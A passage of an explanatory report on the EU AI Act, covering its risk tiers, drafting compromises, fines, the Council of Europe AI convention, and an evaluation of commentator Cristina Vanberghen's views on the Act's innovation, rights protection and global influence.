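# Cristina Vanberghen on the EU AI Act: drafting, adoption and risk-based design

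## Who Cristina Vanberghen is and how the AI Act sorts AI by risk

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed it in April 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024. The Act is risk-based, meaning that the legal duties attached to an AI system increase with the harm its use could do. Cristina Vanberghen, an academic and commentator on European digital policy, has written about the Act since April 2021 and is a senior expert at the Commission.

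### Career and commentary

Most public information about Vanberghen's career comes from author notes, which are promotional and rarely give dates. *Dr Cristina Vanberghen*, a profile from the Indian Society of Artificial Intelligence and Law (ISAIL), describes a French and Romanian national with a doctorate in cyber consumer law who has been a secretary of state in Romania and a director at Deloitte & Touche. The author note to *Beyond NVIDIA's Hype*, Vanberghen's November 2025 article in Modern Diplomacy, says the doctorate is from Leiden. Vanberghen is almost certainly G. Cristina Coteanu, an earlier name that appears on *Cyber consumer law* (2005), a thesis in Leiden's repository, though this is an inference from matching careers. The CV at the back of the thesis lists the same nationalities, a post as secretary of state in the Romanian justice ministry and a directorship at Deloitte &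 Touche in Brussels. Routledge, which published a book by Coteanu on online trading, also mentions a fellowship at Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, a centre that Vanberghen's author note also lists.

The European University Institute in Florence lists Vanberghen in its *Annual Report 2023* as a visiting fellow of its Robert Schuman Centre, with the Université Libre de Bruxelles and the European Institute of Public Administration as home institutions. The Commission post is less clearly documented. The evidence for it comes from the author notes, including a short one in China Observers' *Rare Earths*. They all give the title of senior expert, but none names a department or mentions any part in drafting the Act.

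The post matters because Vanberghen is commenting on a law their own employer proposed. When Vanberghen writes in Modern Diplomacy that the Commission "remains very steadfast in its goals", a staff member is praising the institution, and readers should probably discount the praise a little. But Vanberghen has also criticized the Commission, complaining in *Challenging the Commission's Portfolios* that the jobs assigned to the commissioners fell short of Europe's real challenges and asking for a portfolio dedicated to AI and the digital economy.

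Vanberghen's views on the Act in this report come from an April 2021 post, a September 2024 post and a Modern Diplomacy article of 14 November 2025. The article also recounts a panel talk at the Financial Times AI Summit in London. According to the author note, Vanberghen also writes regularly for Politico and the Financial Times, but the note gives no titles or dates.

### What the tiers are for

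In the 2025 article, Vanberghen writes that unacceptable-risk AI remains illegal, high-risk AI carries heavy obligations such as human oversight and data governance, and low-risk AI gets lighter rules. This outline is accurate but incomplete. Its "low-risk" category includes both systems with a duty of disclosure and systems with almost no duties. It also omits the separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which can serve many tasks, such as the model behind a chatbot.

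The Act's official purpose, which Rangone (2026) quotes in *The Paradoxes of the European Union's AI Regulation*, is to "promote the uptake of human-centric and trustworthy artificial intelligence" while protecting health, safety and fundamental rights and supporting innovation. Fundamental rights are those in the EU Charter, including privacy, non-discrimination and human dignity. The legislators used the risk tiers to trade off the Act's aims against each other.

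The Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with some autonomy and infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. The provider develops the system and puts it on the market, while the deployer uses it in its own work. Most duties fall on the provider, and which duties apply depends mainly on what the system is for rather than how it works inside.

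### Prohibited practices

The 2024 text of Article 5 bans eight practices, and legislators added another ban in 2026. The original eight are:

- Manipulating people with subliminal or deceptive techniques, where this distorts their behaviour and causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.
- Exploiting people's vulnerability due to age, disability or social or economic situation, with the same kind of result.
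- Social scoring, i.e. rating people on their behaviour or personal traits over time, where the score leads to bad treatment in an unrelated context or to treatment out of proportion to what they did.
- Predicting that someone will commit a crime solely from a profile or from personality traits.
- Building facial recognition databases by scraping face images indiscriminately from the internet or from security cameras.
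- Inferring people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons.
- Sorting individuals by biometric data to deduce their race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation.
- Live remote biometric identification in public spaces for law enforcement. Exceptions cover searches for missing people and victims of certain crimes, imminent threats to life, terrorist attacks, and suspects in listed serious crimes.

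Most of these bans apply only under certain conditions, so the top tier is narrower than the word "unacceptable" might suggest. For example, a manipulative shopping app that costs its users a few euros probably doesn't cause the significant harm required for a ban.

The ban on manipulation also has a precedent in consumer law. The ban depends on whether a technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, and so leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken. The EU's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices applies nearly the same test to traders. Coteanu's 2005 thesis works towards an international principle of fair trading that includes a general prohibition, and has a chapter on "electronic agents" that negotiate and conclude contracts. If Coteanu and Vanberghen are the same person, the ban on manipulation is the part of the Act closest to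 Vanberghen's original field.

### High-risk systems

A high-risk system is legal only if it meets a set of requirements. Article 6 sets out two ways a system can be classed as high-risk, each with its own annex.

Annex I covers products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices, lifts and toys. An AI system is high-risk if it is such a product, or a safety component of one, and that law requires an outside body to assess the product rather than letting the maker certify it alone.

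Annex III lists uses of AI in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services (such as credit, insurance and public benefits), law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. A system that operates in one of these areas is covered only if its particular use is listed. For example, the list includes software that grades exams but not software that draws up a school's timetable.

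Article 6(3) then offers providers a way out of Annex III. A listed system escapes the high-risk class if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, which includes not materially influencing the outcome of a decision. To qualify it must do at least one of the following:

- perform a narrow procedural task;
- improve the result of work that a person has already completed;
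- detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the earlier human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
- carry out a preparatory task for an assessment.

A listed system that profiles people cannot use the exemption and is always high-risk, however modest its task. For other listed systems, providers decide for themselves whether the exemption applies. They must document their reasoning and register the system in an EU database, but no authority has to approve the claim in advance. Much therefore depends on providers judging their own products honestly and on authorities checking afterwards.

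The requirements for systems that stay in the class are in Articles 9 to 15:

- **Risk management (Article 9).** The provider identifies foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduces them, and repeats the exercise over the system's lifetime.
- **Data governance (Article 10).** Data for training and testing must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The provider has to look for biases and correct them.
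- **Technical documentation (Article 11).** This must be detailed enough for authorities to check compliance.
- **Record-keeping (Article 12).** The system logs events automatically.
- **Information for deployers (Article 13).** Instructions must cover the system's purpose, accuracy and known limits.
- **Human oversight (Article 14).** The people in charge must be able to understand the output, resist the tendency to over-trust it, override it and stop the system.
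- **Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15).** The level must be "appropriate" to the system's purpose.

The Act sets no numerical threshold for "appropriate", such as a maximum error rate for medical or hiring systems, and leaves much of the detail to technical standards.

### Disclosure, minimal risk and general-purpose models

Article 50 deals with cases where the main worry is that people will not realise AI is involved. Chatbot providers must make sure users know they are dealing with a machine, unless it is obvious. Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must mark the output in a form that software can detect. Deployers must disclose deepfakes and tell people when they are being exposed to emotion recognition or biometric sorting. Writers often call this group "limited risk", but the same duties can also apply to high-risk systems, in addition to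 the high-risk requirements.

All other AI systems, such as spam filters and most video games, are minimal risk. The Act imposes no design requirements on them but encourages voluntary codes of conduct. Other laws, such as data protection law, still apply.

General-purpose models fall outside this scheme because they have no single use to classify. Their providers must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of open-source models are exempt from some of these duties. Stricter rules apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (individual arithmetic steps). Providers of these models must also test them adversarially, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents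 and protect the models against theft and attack.

### An example: ranking job applicants

If a software company sells a retailer a tool that reads job applications and ranks the applicants, the software company is the provider and the retailer is the deployer. The tool is high-risk by default because Annex III includes systems for filtering applications and evaluating candidates.

The software company could not rely on the exemption for preparatory tasks in Article 6(3), even if a human recruiter makes the final choice, because its tool profiles applicants. The Act uses the definition of profiling from EU data protection law, which is automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their performance at work. Ranking applicants by how well they are likely to do the job fits that definition, so the override applies. A simpler tool that copied names and dates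 from CVs into a database would have a much stronger claim to the exemption.

Legislators postponed the high-risk duties in 2026. Once they apply, the software company must:

- Meet the requirements of Articles 9 to 15. If the tool learned from the retailer's past hiring, for example, this means checking whether it has picked up a bias against women or older applicants.
- Run a quality management system and keep the technical documentation for ten years.
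- Assess the tool's conformity with the Act before selling it. For employment systems the provider does this internally, with no outside body involved.
- Sign a declaration of conformity, affix the CE marking (the EU's product compliance label) and register the tool in the EU database.
- Monitor the tool after sale, correct faults and report serious incidents to the authorities.

The retailer must:

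- Follow the instructions, monitor the tool, and suspend its use and alert the provider and the authorities if it appears to pose a risk.
- Put oversight in the hands of people with the competence, training and authority to overrule the ranking.
- Make sure that any data it controls and feeds into the tool are relevant and sufficiently representative.
- Keep the logs under its control for at least six months.
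- Tell applicants that it is using the tool. If it also uses the tool on its own staff, say for promotions, it must inform them and their representatives beforehand.
- Explain the tool's role and the main elements of the decision, on request, to an applicant whom the decision significantly and adversely affects.

A public employer would also have to assess the tool's impact on fundamental rights before first using it, but the retailer does not have to because it is an ordinary private company. The retailer would have many more duties if it set up a general chatbot to rank applicants instead of using the specialist tool, because a deployer that repurposes a system for a high-risk use legally becomes its provider and takes on all of a provider's duties.

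If the software company added a feature that monitored the retailer's employees through their webcams and scored their mood from their faces and voices, both companies would be breaking the law, because Article 5 bans both selling and using a system for this purpose. Documentation, human oversight and the employees' consent would not make the feature legal. The ban has applied since February 2025, and the Commission's guidelines from that month extend it to candidates during recruitment.

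The exception for medical or safety reasons is narrow. The Commission interprets it to exclude general monitoring of stress at work, even if the employer's aim is to spot burnout. Using a camera to detect a driver's fatigue does not require the exception, because the Act's recitals treat fatigue as a physical state, not an emotion. An emotion-reading system that qualifies for the exception is still high-risk under the biometrics section of Annex III. The retailer's feature would also be high-risk if it watched shoppers instead of staff. The Act would allow it, with a duty to inform the shoppers, though data protection law might still forbid it.

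## The 2021 proposal and the compromises of 2023

On 22 April 2021, the day after the Commission published its proposal, Vanberghen argued in a post that failing to regulate AI would have hurt the EU's strategic interests. She added that commercial innovation already outpaced military research in many areas. This argument about Europe's power is an awkward fit for a law that has never applied to military AI.

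### The strategic argument and the military exclusion

The European Commission's proposal, *Harmonised rules on Artificial Intelligence (Artificial Intelligence Act)* (2021), exempted systems "developed or used exclusively for military purposes". The Council of the European Union, where member states' governments negotiate EU laws, then extended the exemption to national security in its *Presidency compromise text* (2021), which Slovenia drafted as chair that November. France led the governments pushing for this extension, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *Enforcement spotlight spring 2026* (2026). Campaigners wanted a tighter clause, and the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law's *Scope of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act (AIA)* (2022) offered governments and MEPs alternative wording.

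The final law exempts AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, regardless of who uses it, including private contractors. Its recitals, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, give two reasons: national security is the sole responsibility of member states under the EU treaties, and international law is a better framework for regulating lethal force.

The word "exclusively" means that the Act still covers some uses of military technology. If a police force borrows a military surveillance system, the Act applies to the police's use of it. A company that sells one product to both armies and airports must also make that product comply. If, as Vanberghen argues, armies increasingly buy technology that companies first developed for civilians, then a law on civilian products affects much of what armies buy. This effect is indirect, and it is limited to improving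 the documentation and testing of dual-use products. The Act can't supply products that Europe lacks.

The EU might also benefit strategically if foreign companies and governments copied its rules, known as the Brussels Effect, or if European companies found one law easier to deal with than 27 national ones. Calderaro and Blumfelde (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and EU security*, doubted that influence over rules would achieve much, concluding that the EU had few other tools for global leadership because it lacked a leading AI industry and a coherent defence strategy. Fidato and Lonardo (2025), in *The foreign affairs aspects of the Artificial Intelligence Policy*, found that EU institutions hoped regulation would eventually make Europe competitive, but that events were not supporting this hope.

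According to Funcas' *EU Dependence on U.S. Technology* (2026), the EU imports 80% of its digital technologies from the United States and China, and American companies hold 70% of the European cloud market. Euronews' *Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity plan amid dependence on US models* (2026) describes a similar dependence in AI.

These figures are consistent with Vanberghen's claim that not regulating would have been worse. Europe depended on American technology long before the Act, and without the Act it might have had the same dependence plus a patchwork of national laws. But the figures are evidence against the stronger claim that regulation is enough to secure Europe's strategic position.

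No known op-ed or talk by Vanberghen dates from the negotiations that followed, so their view of the disputes below is unknown. The Council agreed its position in December 2022 and the Parliament in June 2023. The two then negotiated with the Commission in trilogues, which are closed meetings to settle a single text, and reached a deal on 8 December 2023.

### Police use of live facial recognition

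Real-time remote biometric identification means comparing people's faces, or other bodily data, with a database as they pass a camera. The Commission proposed to ban police from doing this in public spaces, with exceptions for:

- finding specific victims of crime, including missing children;
- preventing an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack;
- finding suspects in any of 32 types of offence listed in the EU's arrest warrant law, if the maximum sentence was at least three years.

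Margrethe Vestager, the Commission vice-president presenting the proposal, called these "very narrow exceptions that are strictly defined, limited and regulated" (SiliconANGLE, 2021). They were broader than that description suggests, since the list of 32 offences includes fraud and product piracy as well as terrorism and murder.

The Council wanted wider exceptions. Its text added threats to critical infrastructure, dropped the requirement that a threat be imminent, and let police look for suspects in other offences carrying at least five years in prison. The Parliament instead voted for a complete ban on live identification in public, by police or anyone else. It also wanted to ban searches of recorded footage, except where a court approved one to investigate a serious crime.

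Biometric Update's *Real-time remote biometrics banned in EU* notes that the December deal departed from the Parliament's full ban. The deal kept the exceptions but made them narrower than the Council or even the Commission had proposed. The final text, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5* reproduces, raises the sentence threshold for suspects to four years and replaces the 32 offences with a list of 16 in an annex. It allows searches for missing people, but limits searches for victims to cases of abduction, trafficking and sexual exploitation.

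Police also face procedural conditions. Their country must first pass a law allowing live identification. They may use it only to confirm the identity of a specific person they are looking for, and must assess the effects on fundamental rights beforehand. A court or independent authority must approve each use in advance. In an urgent case, police can start without approval, but they must request it within 24 hours. If it is refused, they must stop and delete the data.

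The larger gap is probably recorded footage, because the final law omits the Parliament's proposed ban on searching it. Such searches are classed as high-risk instead, and police can seek approval up to 48 hours afterwards. They need no approval to initially identify a suspect based on objective facts linked to the offence. Verfassungsblog's *AI Act and the Prohibition of Real-Time Biometric Identification* (2024) asks whether the whole ban is "much ado about nothing", given how much use the law still permits.

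A lot therefore depends on what counts as "real-time". Under the Commission's guidelines, which the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* examines, police cannot get around the real-time rules by adding a minor delay to a live system and calling the result a recording. Searching last week's station footage does not count as real-time, though it can reveal just as much about where someone has been.

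### General-purpose models

The Commission's proposal classified systems by intended use and had no specific rules for general-purpose AI. Slovenia's 2021 compromise text stated that selling a general-purpose system did not by itself bring the system under the law. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and its popularity surprised EU legislators (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024, *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*).

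A week after ChatGPT's release, the Council adopted a position extending the high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems that might be put to a high-risk use. The Commission would work out the details later, and a provider could avoid the duties by ruling out all high-risk uses in its instructions. But a provider can hardly assess every use its customers might think of. In *Regulating ChatGPT and other Large Generative AI Models*, Hacker, Engel and Mauer (2023) argued for minimum standards for all large generative models and heavier duties only for specific high-risk applications.

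The Parliament instead wrote separate duties for "foundation models", its term for general-purpose models. Developers would have to test their models, govern their training data, and reduce risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law. The Berkman Klein Center (2023) reported concerns that such broad aims would be hard to turn into concrete safeguards. It also described an open letter in which more than 150 executives, from companies including Siemens, Airbus and Renault, warned that the law could damage Europe's competitiveness and technological autonomy. Like Vanberghen, the executives made a strategic argument, but they reached the opposite conclusion.

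By autumn 2023 the Parliament and Spain, then chairing the Council, favoured a tiered system with stricter rules for "high-impact" models. The talks stalled on 10 November because Germany, France and Italy rejected this system (Bareis, 2023). Later that month the three governments proposed "mandatory self-regulation" through codes of conduct. Developers would publish information about each model's capabilities and limits, with no penalties at first. The governments argued that the Act should regulate uses of AI rather than the technology, and that untested rules could hold back European developers. Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany were young companies trying to catch up with American ones.

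Opponents replied that a code without penalties was not regulation. In an op-ed that Euronews (2023) published two days before the deal, the AI4People Institute, an AI ethics group, called the plan "ridiculous" and accused lobbyists of attacking the democratic process. Social Europe's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act* cites research by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, which found that industry accounted for 86% of senior Commission officials' meetings on AI in 2023. For members of the Parliament, the share was 66%, up from 56% in 2019–22. These figures show who had access to policymakers, but not whose arguments changed the text.

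There is also a practical case for binding rules on the model itself. A small company that builds a recruitment tool on someone else's model often can't see how the developer trained the model or fix its flaws. If the law regulates only the final use, the small company carries the legal risk for problems the developer is better placed to solve.

The deal imposed binding duties on two levels: basic ones for all general-purpose models, and stricter ones for those with systemic risk, which the law presumes above 10^25 training operations. A common approximation for the training compute of a language model is

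training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

where parameters are the model's adjustable numbers and tokens are the word fragments it learns from. A model with 400 billion parameters would cross the line at about 4.2 trillion tokens.

Developers have two weeks to notify the Commission once a model reaches the threshold, or once they know it will. They can then argue that the model does not pose systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, based on factors such as its number of users, and can change the threshold as technology advances. Compute is a crude measure of danger, but developers can estimate it before training starts.

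France, Germany and Italy failed to prevent binding rules but got part of what they wanted. Developers can follow a code of practice to show compliance, and the threshold was high enough to spare European companies at first. When the deal was struck, the Commission thought the threshold would cover OpenAI's GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini. According to *The regulation of foundation models in the EU AI Act* (Genna, 2024), the issue remained unsettled until the governments' ambassadors approved the text on 2 February 2024.

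### Assessing effects on fundamental rights

The Commission did not propose that deployers, the organisations that use high-risk AI, carry out a separate assessment of fundamental rights. Providers would manage risks when designing a system, and deployers would use the provider's information for the impact assessments that data protection law already required. The Council took broadly the same approach.

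The Parliament thought this missed harms that depend on where and how a system is used. A vendor of fraud-detection software, for example, may not know that a particular welfare office serves many recent migrants with incomplete records. The Parliament's text therefore required nearly all deployers of high-risk systems to assess, before first use, the likely effects on rights, including harm to marginalised groups, and to plan how to reduce any harm. A deployer that could not produce such a plan would have to refrain from using the system. Larger deployers would also have to involve representatives of the people affected.

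The final duty, in Article 27, is much narrower. It covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI to assess creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. They must describe how and how often they will use the system, who is likely to be affected, the specific risks, how humans will oversee the system, and what they will do if something goes wrong. They then send the results to the authorities.

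Legislators dropped both the duty to involve affected people and the explicit duty not to go ahead without a plan. So a public body could identify a serious risk, describe its complaints procedure and still satisfy Article 27, though other laws might stop it from going ahead. In 2026, legislators also postponed the Article 27 duty, along with others.

### Fines

The maximum fine rose from 6% of a company's worldwide annual turnover in the proposal to 7% in the final law. For most companies, the limit is that percentage or a fixed sum, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the final law uses whichever is lower.

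| Breach | Commission, 2021 | Parliament, 2023 | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices | €30m or 6% | €40m or 7% | €35m or 7% |
| Data governance for high-risk systems | €30m or 6% | €20m or 4% | €15m or 3% |
| Most other duties | €20m or 4% | €10m or 2% | €15m or 3% |
| Misleading the authorities | €10m or 2% | €5m or 1% | €7.5m or 1% |

The headline figure is a bit misleading, because only the fines for prohibited practices went up. A company with a turnover of €1 billion that trained a high-risk system on badly flawed data would have faced a fine of up to €60 million under the proposal, compared with up to €30 million under the law. Since far more companies sell high-risk systems than prohibited ones, the negotiations probably reduced the fines that most companies need to worry about.

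Fines for providers of general-purpose models are also capped at €15 million or 3%, and the Commission itself enforces the rules. Its powers over these models, including the power to demand access to them, took effect on 2 August 2026. The unit responsible for evaluating them had 36 staff at the time, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026).

### Reactions to the December deal

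Rights groups mostly focused on facial recognition. European Digital Rights, a network of campaign organisations, objected that the EU was taking steps to legalise live facial recognition in public, and Amnesty International called the lack of a full ban a missed opportunity. Their complaint is fair if the Act is compared with the Parliament's text, but weaker if it is compared with having no Act, because the Act does not itself authorise police to use the technology and adds conditions where national law does.

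DigitalEurope, a technology trade association, made the opposite complaint, saying that the late rules on foundation models had abandoned the principle of regulating uses rather than technology. French president Emmanuel Macron warned within days that Europe risked regulating things it would no longer produce or invent. From the labour side, Ponce Del Castillo argues almost the reverse in *The AI Act*, calling the Act "a deregulatory regulation" whose purpose from the start was to restrict AI companies as little as possible.

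The day after the deal was reached, the law professor Philipp Hacker praised parts of it but worried about what it left out. Hacker (2023) compared Europe's reliance on foreign AI to its earlier reliance on imported oil and gas, and called for a well-funded European version of DARPA, the American defence research agency. Like Vanberghen in 2021, Hacker treated AI as a matter of strategic interest, but proposed public funding for research as the remedy.

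## Vanberghen's verdict on the adopted Act, 2024 to 2026

Vanberghen is not known to have written an op-ed or given a talk marking the Act's adoption in spring 2024. The next dated comment is a September 2024 post about an international treaty on AI. Vanberghen's fullest judgment of the Act, in the Modern Diplomacy article of November 2025, is broadly favourable. Vanberghen thinks the Act protects people's rights and has become a model for other countries, but wants lighter rules so that Europe can keep up with the United States and China.

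### The AI convention and "shared competences"

The September 2024 post was about the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 countries and is separate from the EU. Agence Europe's *European Union among first signatories of Council of Europe’s Framework Convention* lists the United States, the United Kingdom and Israel among those that signed with the EU in Vilnius on 5 September.

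The convention sets out principles such as transparency, non-discrimination and access to remedies, which each party puts into effect through its own laws. It applies to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other companies, each party can either apply the convention's obligations or take other appropriate measures, according to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024). The EU chose to apply the obligations, mainly through the AI Act, so joining probably changed little for companies in Europe.

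Vanberghen's post refers to "shared competences". In EU law, a competence is shared when both the EU and its member states may legislate, as they may on the internal market. The phrase partly fits, because the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2024/2218* (2024) rests on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, the internal market article. But according to the same decision, the EU has "exclusive external competence" to sign the convention, and only the EU should become a party.

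The reasoning is that the convention covers much of the same ground as the AI Act, so joining it could affect common EU rules or alter their scope. When an agreement could do this, the treaties give the EU alone the power to sign it. The phrase "shared competences" is therefore defensible as a description of the policy area, but it is wrong about who could sign.

Member states keep some role. National security remains their responsibility, and the convention excludes it. The EU also wants 27 votes in the body that oversees the convention, one for each member state. If it can't get them, the Commission should propose letting the member states join as well, though they would be using the EU's power with its authorization.

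The European Parliament consented to the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence in March 2026 by 455 votes to 101, as European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026) approved the convention in April and repeats the earlier claim that the EU has exclusive competence.

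### The London talk and the 2025 article

Vanberghen spoke on the opening panel of the Financial Times AI Summit in London and based the Modern Diplomacy article on the experience. In it, Vanberghen describes China, America and Europe as running on different clocks. China's is fast and driven by pragmatism and scale, America's follows the market, and Europe's is slow and guided by safety and precaution. Vanberghen wants governments to coordinate these speeds so that safety keeps pace with innovation, and hopes Europe might lead the effort.

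When the moderator asked whether an international treaty on AI was possible, Vanberghen agreed and described one that would let countries apply their own rules within a shared framework. The Council of Europe's convention already fits that description, although the article doesn't mention it. Such a treaty can still be limited. Vanberghen warns about the militarization of AI, but the convention excludes national defence and national security.

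The article omits the Act's rules on general-purpose models. This is odd, because the race between America and China that Vanberghen describes is largely about such models, and the rules are the Act's most direct response to it.

### Does the Act hold back innovation?

Vanberghen writes that Europe "protects rights yet risks falling behind on the innovation frontier" and calls for a lighter rulebook, but doesn't say which provisions should be removed. Vanberghen cites $320 billion of private investment behind America's AI plan and $98 billion of Chinese spending in 2025. These figures indicate how much money Europe's rivals have, but they don't establish whether regulation holds Europe back. None of the Act's high-risk duties had taken effect when Vanberghen was writing, though some companies may have dropped projects in anticipation of them.

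Other critics are much harsher. Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?* predicts that the Act and EU data protection law together will make Europe miss the transformation that AI brings. It opens with a remark by Gabriele Mazzini, the main author of the Act's draft, that alarmism and time pressure do not produce solid laws.

Vanberghen's best reply is the idea of "high-tech narcissism", the belief that technological progress is the same as human progress. If that belief is mistaken, being slower than America is not in itself a failure. This is a reasonable answer to someone who cares only about speed. It works less well against Silicon Continent's example of self-driving cars, which it says cut the risk of accidents, deaths and injuries by 91%. If that figure is even roughly right, slow adoption means more deaths, and someone who puts people before technology should want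 the cars sooner.

Zach Meyers, a specialist in regulation, is more concerned with how authorities apply the Act. In *Implementing the AI Act*, a paper for the Centre for European Reform, Meyers (2024) called implementation the first big test of the Commission's promise to simplify EU rules. Each country can have several authorities enforcing the Act, and different kinds are likely to interpret it differently. For example, a company selling a hiring tool in ten countries might answer to a data protection authority in one and a labour inspectorate in another, and get different advice from each. Meyers also warned of "turf wars" between authorities.

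A lighter rulebook would not necessarily solve this problem, because ten authorities could still disagree about a shorter law. The Act is also one of many recent EU digital laws. Meyers (2025), in *Better Regulation and the EU’s Artificial Intelligence Act*, notes that the previous Commission's term produced laws on digital competition, online safety and cybersecurity as well. Small companies probably find the combined load hardest to manage, because they have fewer lawyers to work out which laws apply.

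In *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Martin Ebers supports regulating AI by risk but argues that important provisions of the Act fail to do so. For example, under the high-risk list, software that grades exams at one small college is subject to the same core duties as software that grades them for a whole country, although the second could harm far more people. A system's benefits also have no effect on its classification.

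The argument for a fixed list is that it helps companies know their obligations before they invest. If authorities weighed the risks and benefits of every product separately, the duties might fit each product better but would be harder to predict. Vanberghen hints at this defence when she says the framework gives regulators and innovators a "roadmap", but in the article she doesn't develop it or respond to the criticism that the tiers are badly drawn.

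### Does the Act protect rights?

Vanberghen treats the protection of rights as an achievement of the Act. Smuha and Yeung, however, argue in *The European Union's AI Act* that many key provisions hand regulatory tasks to AI providers without adequate oversight or means of redress, and that the Act may deliver far less than promised.

The rules on hiring tools show this. Providers of these tools assess their own compliance. A rejected applicant can complain to an authority and, in some cases, demand an explanation from the employer, but the Act gives the applicant no right to compensation. Other laws might provide one, for instance if the applicant can prove discrimination.

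Technical standards could make self-assessment more rigorous by specifying what a provider has to test. But in the 5Rights Foundation's *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025), campaign groups complain that corporations heavily influence how the standards are written.

Vanberghen does not answer this criticism in the article. She writes that the Act's safeguards make AI systems "resilient, auditable, and accountable", without discussing who does the auditing. Self-assessment is common in EU product law, and requiring outside approval for every high-risk system would add to the costs that Vanberghen wants to reduce. But under self-assessment, protection depends on authorities having the staff to check products after they go on sale. It was impossible to judge in November 2025 whether those checks would be adequate, because the duties for high-risk systems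 did not yet apply.

### Is the Act a global benchmark?

Vanberghen calls the Act "the global benchmark for transparency, accountability, and risk management" and credits the Brussels Effect for that status. She names California, Canada and Japan as places that have drawn on the Act.

Vanberghen told the London panel that California's new AI bill was modelled on the EU Act. She most likely meant the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which the state's governor signed in September 2025. It covers developers of models that took more than 10^26 operations to train, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. These developers must report critical safety incidents to the state, and the largest must also publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks.

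These duties resemble the EU's rules for the most powerful general-purpose models, so some European influence is plausible, but "modelled on" is too strong. The Californian law has no list of prohibited practices and no high-risk category, and it would not affect an ordinary hiring tool. California's legislators had also passed their own bill on frontier models in 2024, which the governor vetoed.

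Canada's federal government once planned a law similar to the EU Act. Its proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act would have regulated "high-impact" systems. Stevenson and da Mota recount in *Canada Cannot Compete on AI Regulation, but It Can Coordinate It* that the bill died when Parliament's session ended in January 2025, after nearly three years and without producing an enforceable rule. Three weeks before Vanberghen's article, Lethbridge News Now's *EU won’t ‘lecture’ Canada as it pushes ahead with tech, AI regulation* (2025) described a Canadian policy that put less emphasis on regulation and more on adoption.

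The provinces provide better evidence. According to the law firm Miller Thomson, Alberta's privacy commissioner suggested in an August 2025 report that the province align its AI framework with the EU Act. Paul Samson, who heads a Canadian think tank on international governance, probably describes Canada's attitude best. He says in Future of Good's *A race to regulate* that Canadian policymakers are looking at the EU's rules and would adopt parts of them, but not the whole.

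Japan is the weakest of Vanberghen's examples. Its AI law of May 2025 is mainly meant to promote AI research and use. Companies are expected to cooperate with government policy, but the law sets no fines. If Japanese officials studied the EU Act while drafting their own law, they seem to have chosen a different approach.

South Korea would have been a better example. Its AI law, passed in December 2024, puts extra duties on "high-impact" AI and requires companies to tell users when they are dealing with generative AI. The Observer Research Foundation's *The European Union A.I. Act 2024* (2025) also describes the Act as a potential policy template for other states. At a workshop hosted by Ivey Business School, Marc Rotenberg of the Center for AI and Digital Policy argued that a Brussels Effect is emerging, and pointed out that Canada had signed the Council of Europe's convention in February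 2025.

The convention may turn out to be the EU's more effective route to influence. The Commission wrote in its 2024 proposal that the convention would promote key concepts of the EU's approach among other countries. But a country can sign the convention without copying the Act's tiers, fines or list of high-risk uses, so a signature is only weak evidence of a Brussels Effect.

Vanberghen's wish for a lighter rulebook is also in some tension with the pride in Europe's global influence. In *The EU's AI Power Play*, Csernatoni (2025) warns that the EU's turn towards deregulation could damage its credibility in setting norms, and recommends more investment and European digital infrastructure. In the European Liberal Forum's *Is There Still a Brussels Effect for Artificial Intelligence?*, Charles Mok likewise argues that Europe has to move beyond exporting regulation. Vanberghen could reply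 that other countries will copy a simple law more readily than a complicated one. That may be true, but governments might also hesitate to copy a law that the EU is still rewriting.

### "Rumors" of a delay

The campaign to "stop the clock", or postpone the Act's remaining deadlines, was already public in July 2025. The heads of major European companies asked the Commission's president for a two-year pause, as Cooley's *European CEOs Urge Brussels to Halt Landmark AI Act* (2025) records. Industry groups argued that companies could not prepare for the high-risk duties because the technical standards were late. The campaigners behind the 5Rights letter replied that industry was mainly responsible for the delay.

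The complaint about standards had some merit. According to an analysis on PubAffairs Bruxelles, the Act puts off clarity about definitions and rules, sometimes deliberately. A company told to make its product appropriately accurate would want to know what level of accuracy that means before the duty takes effect.

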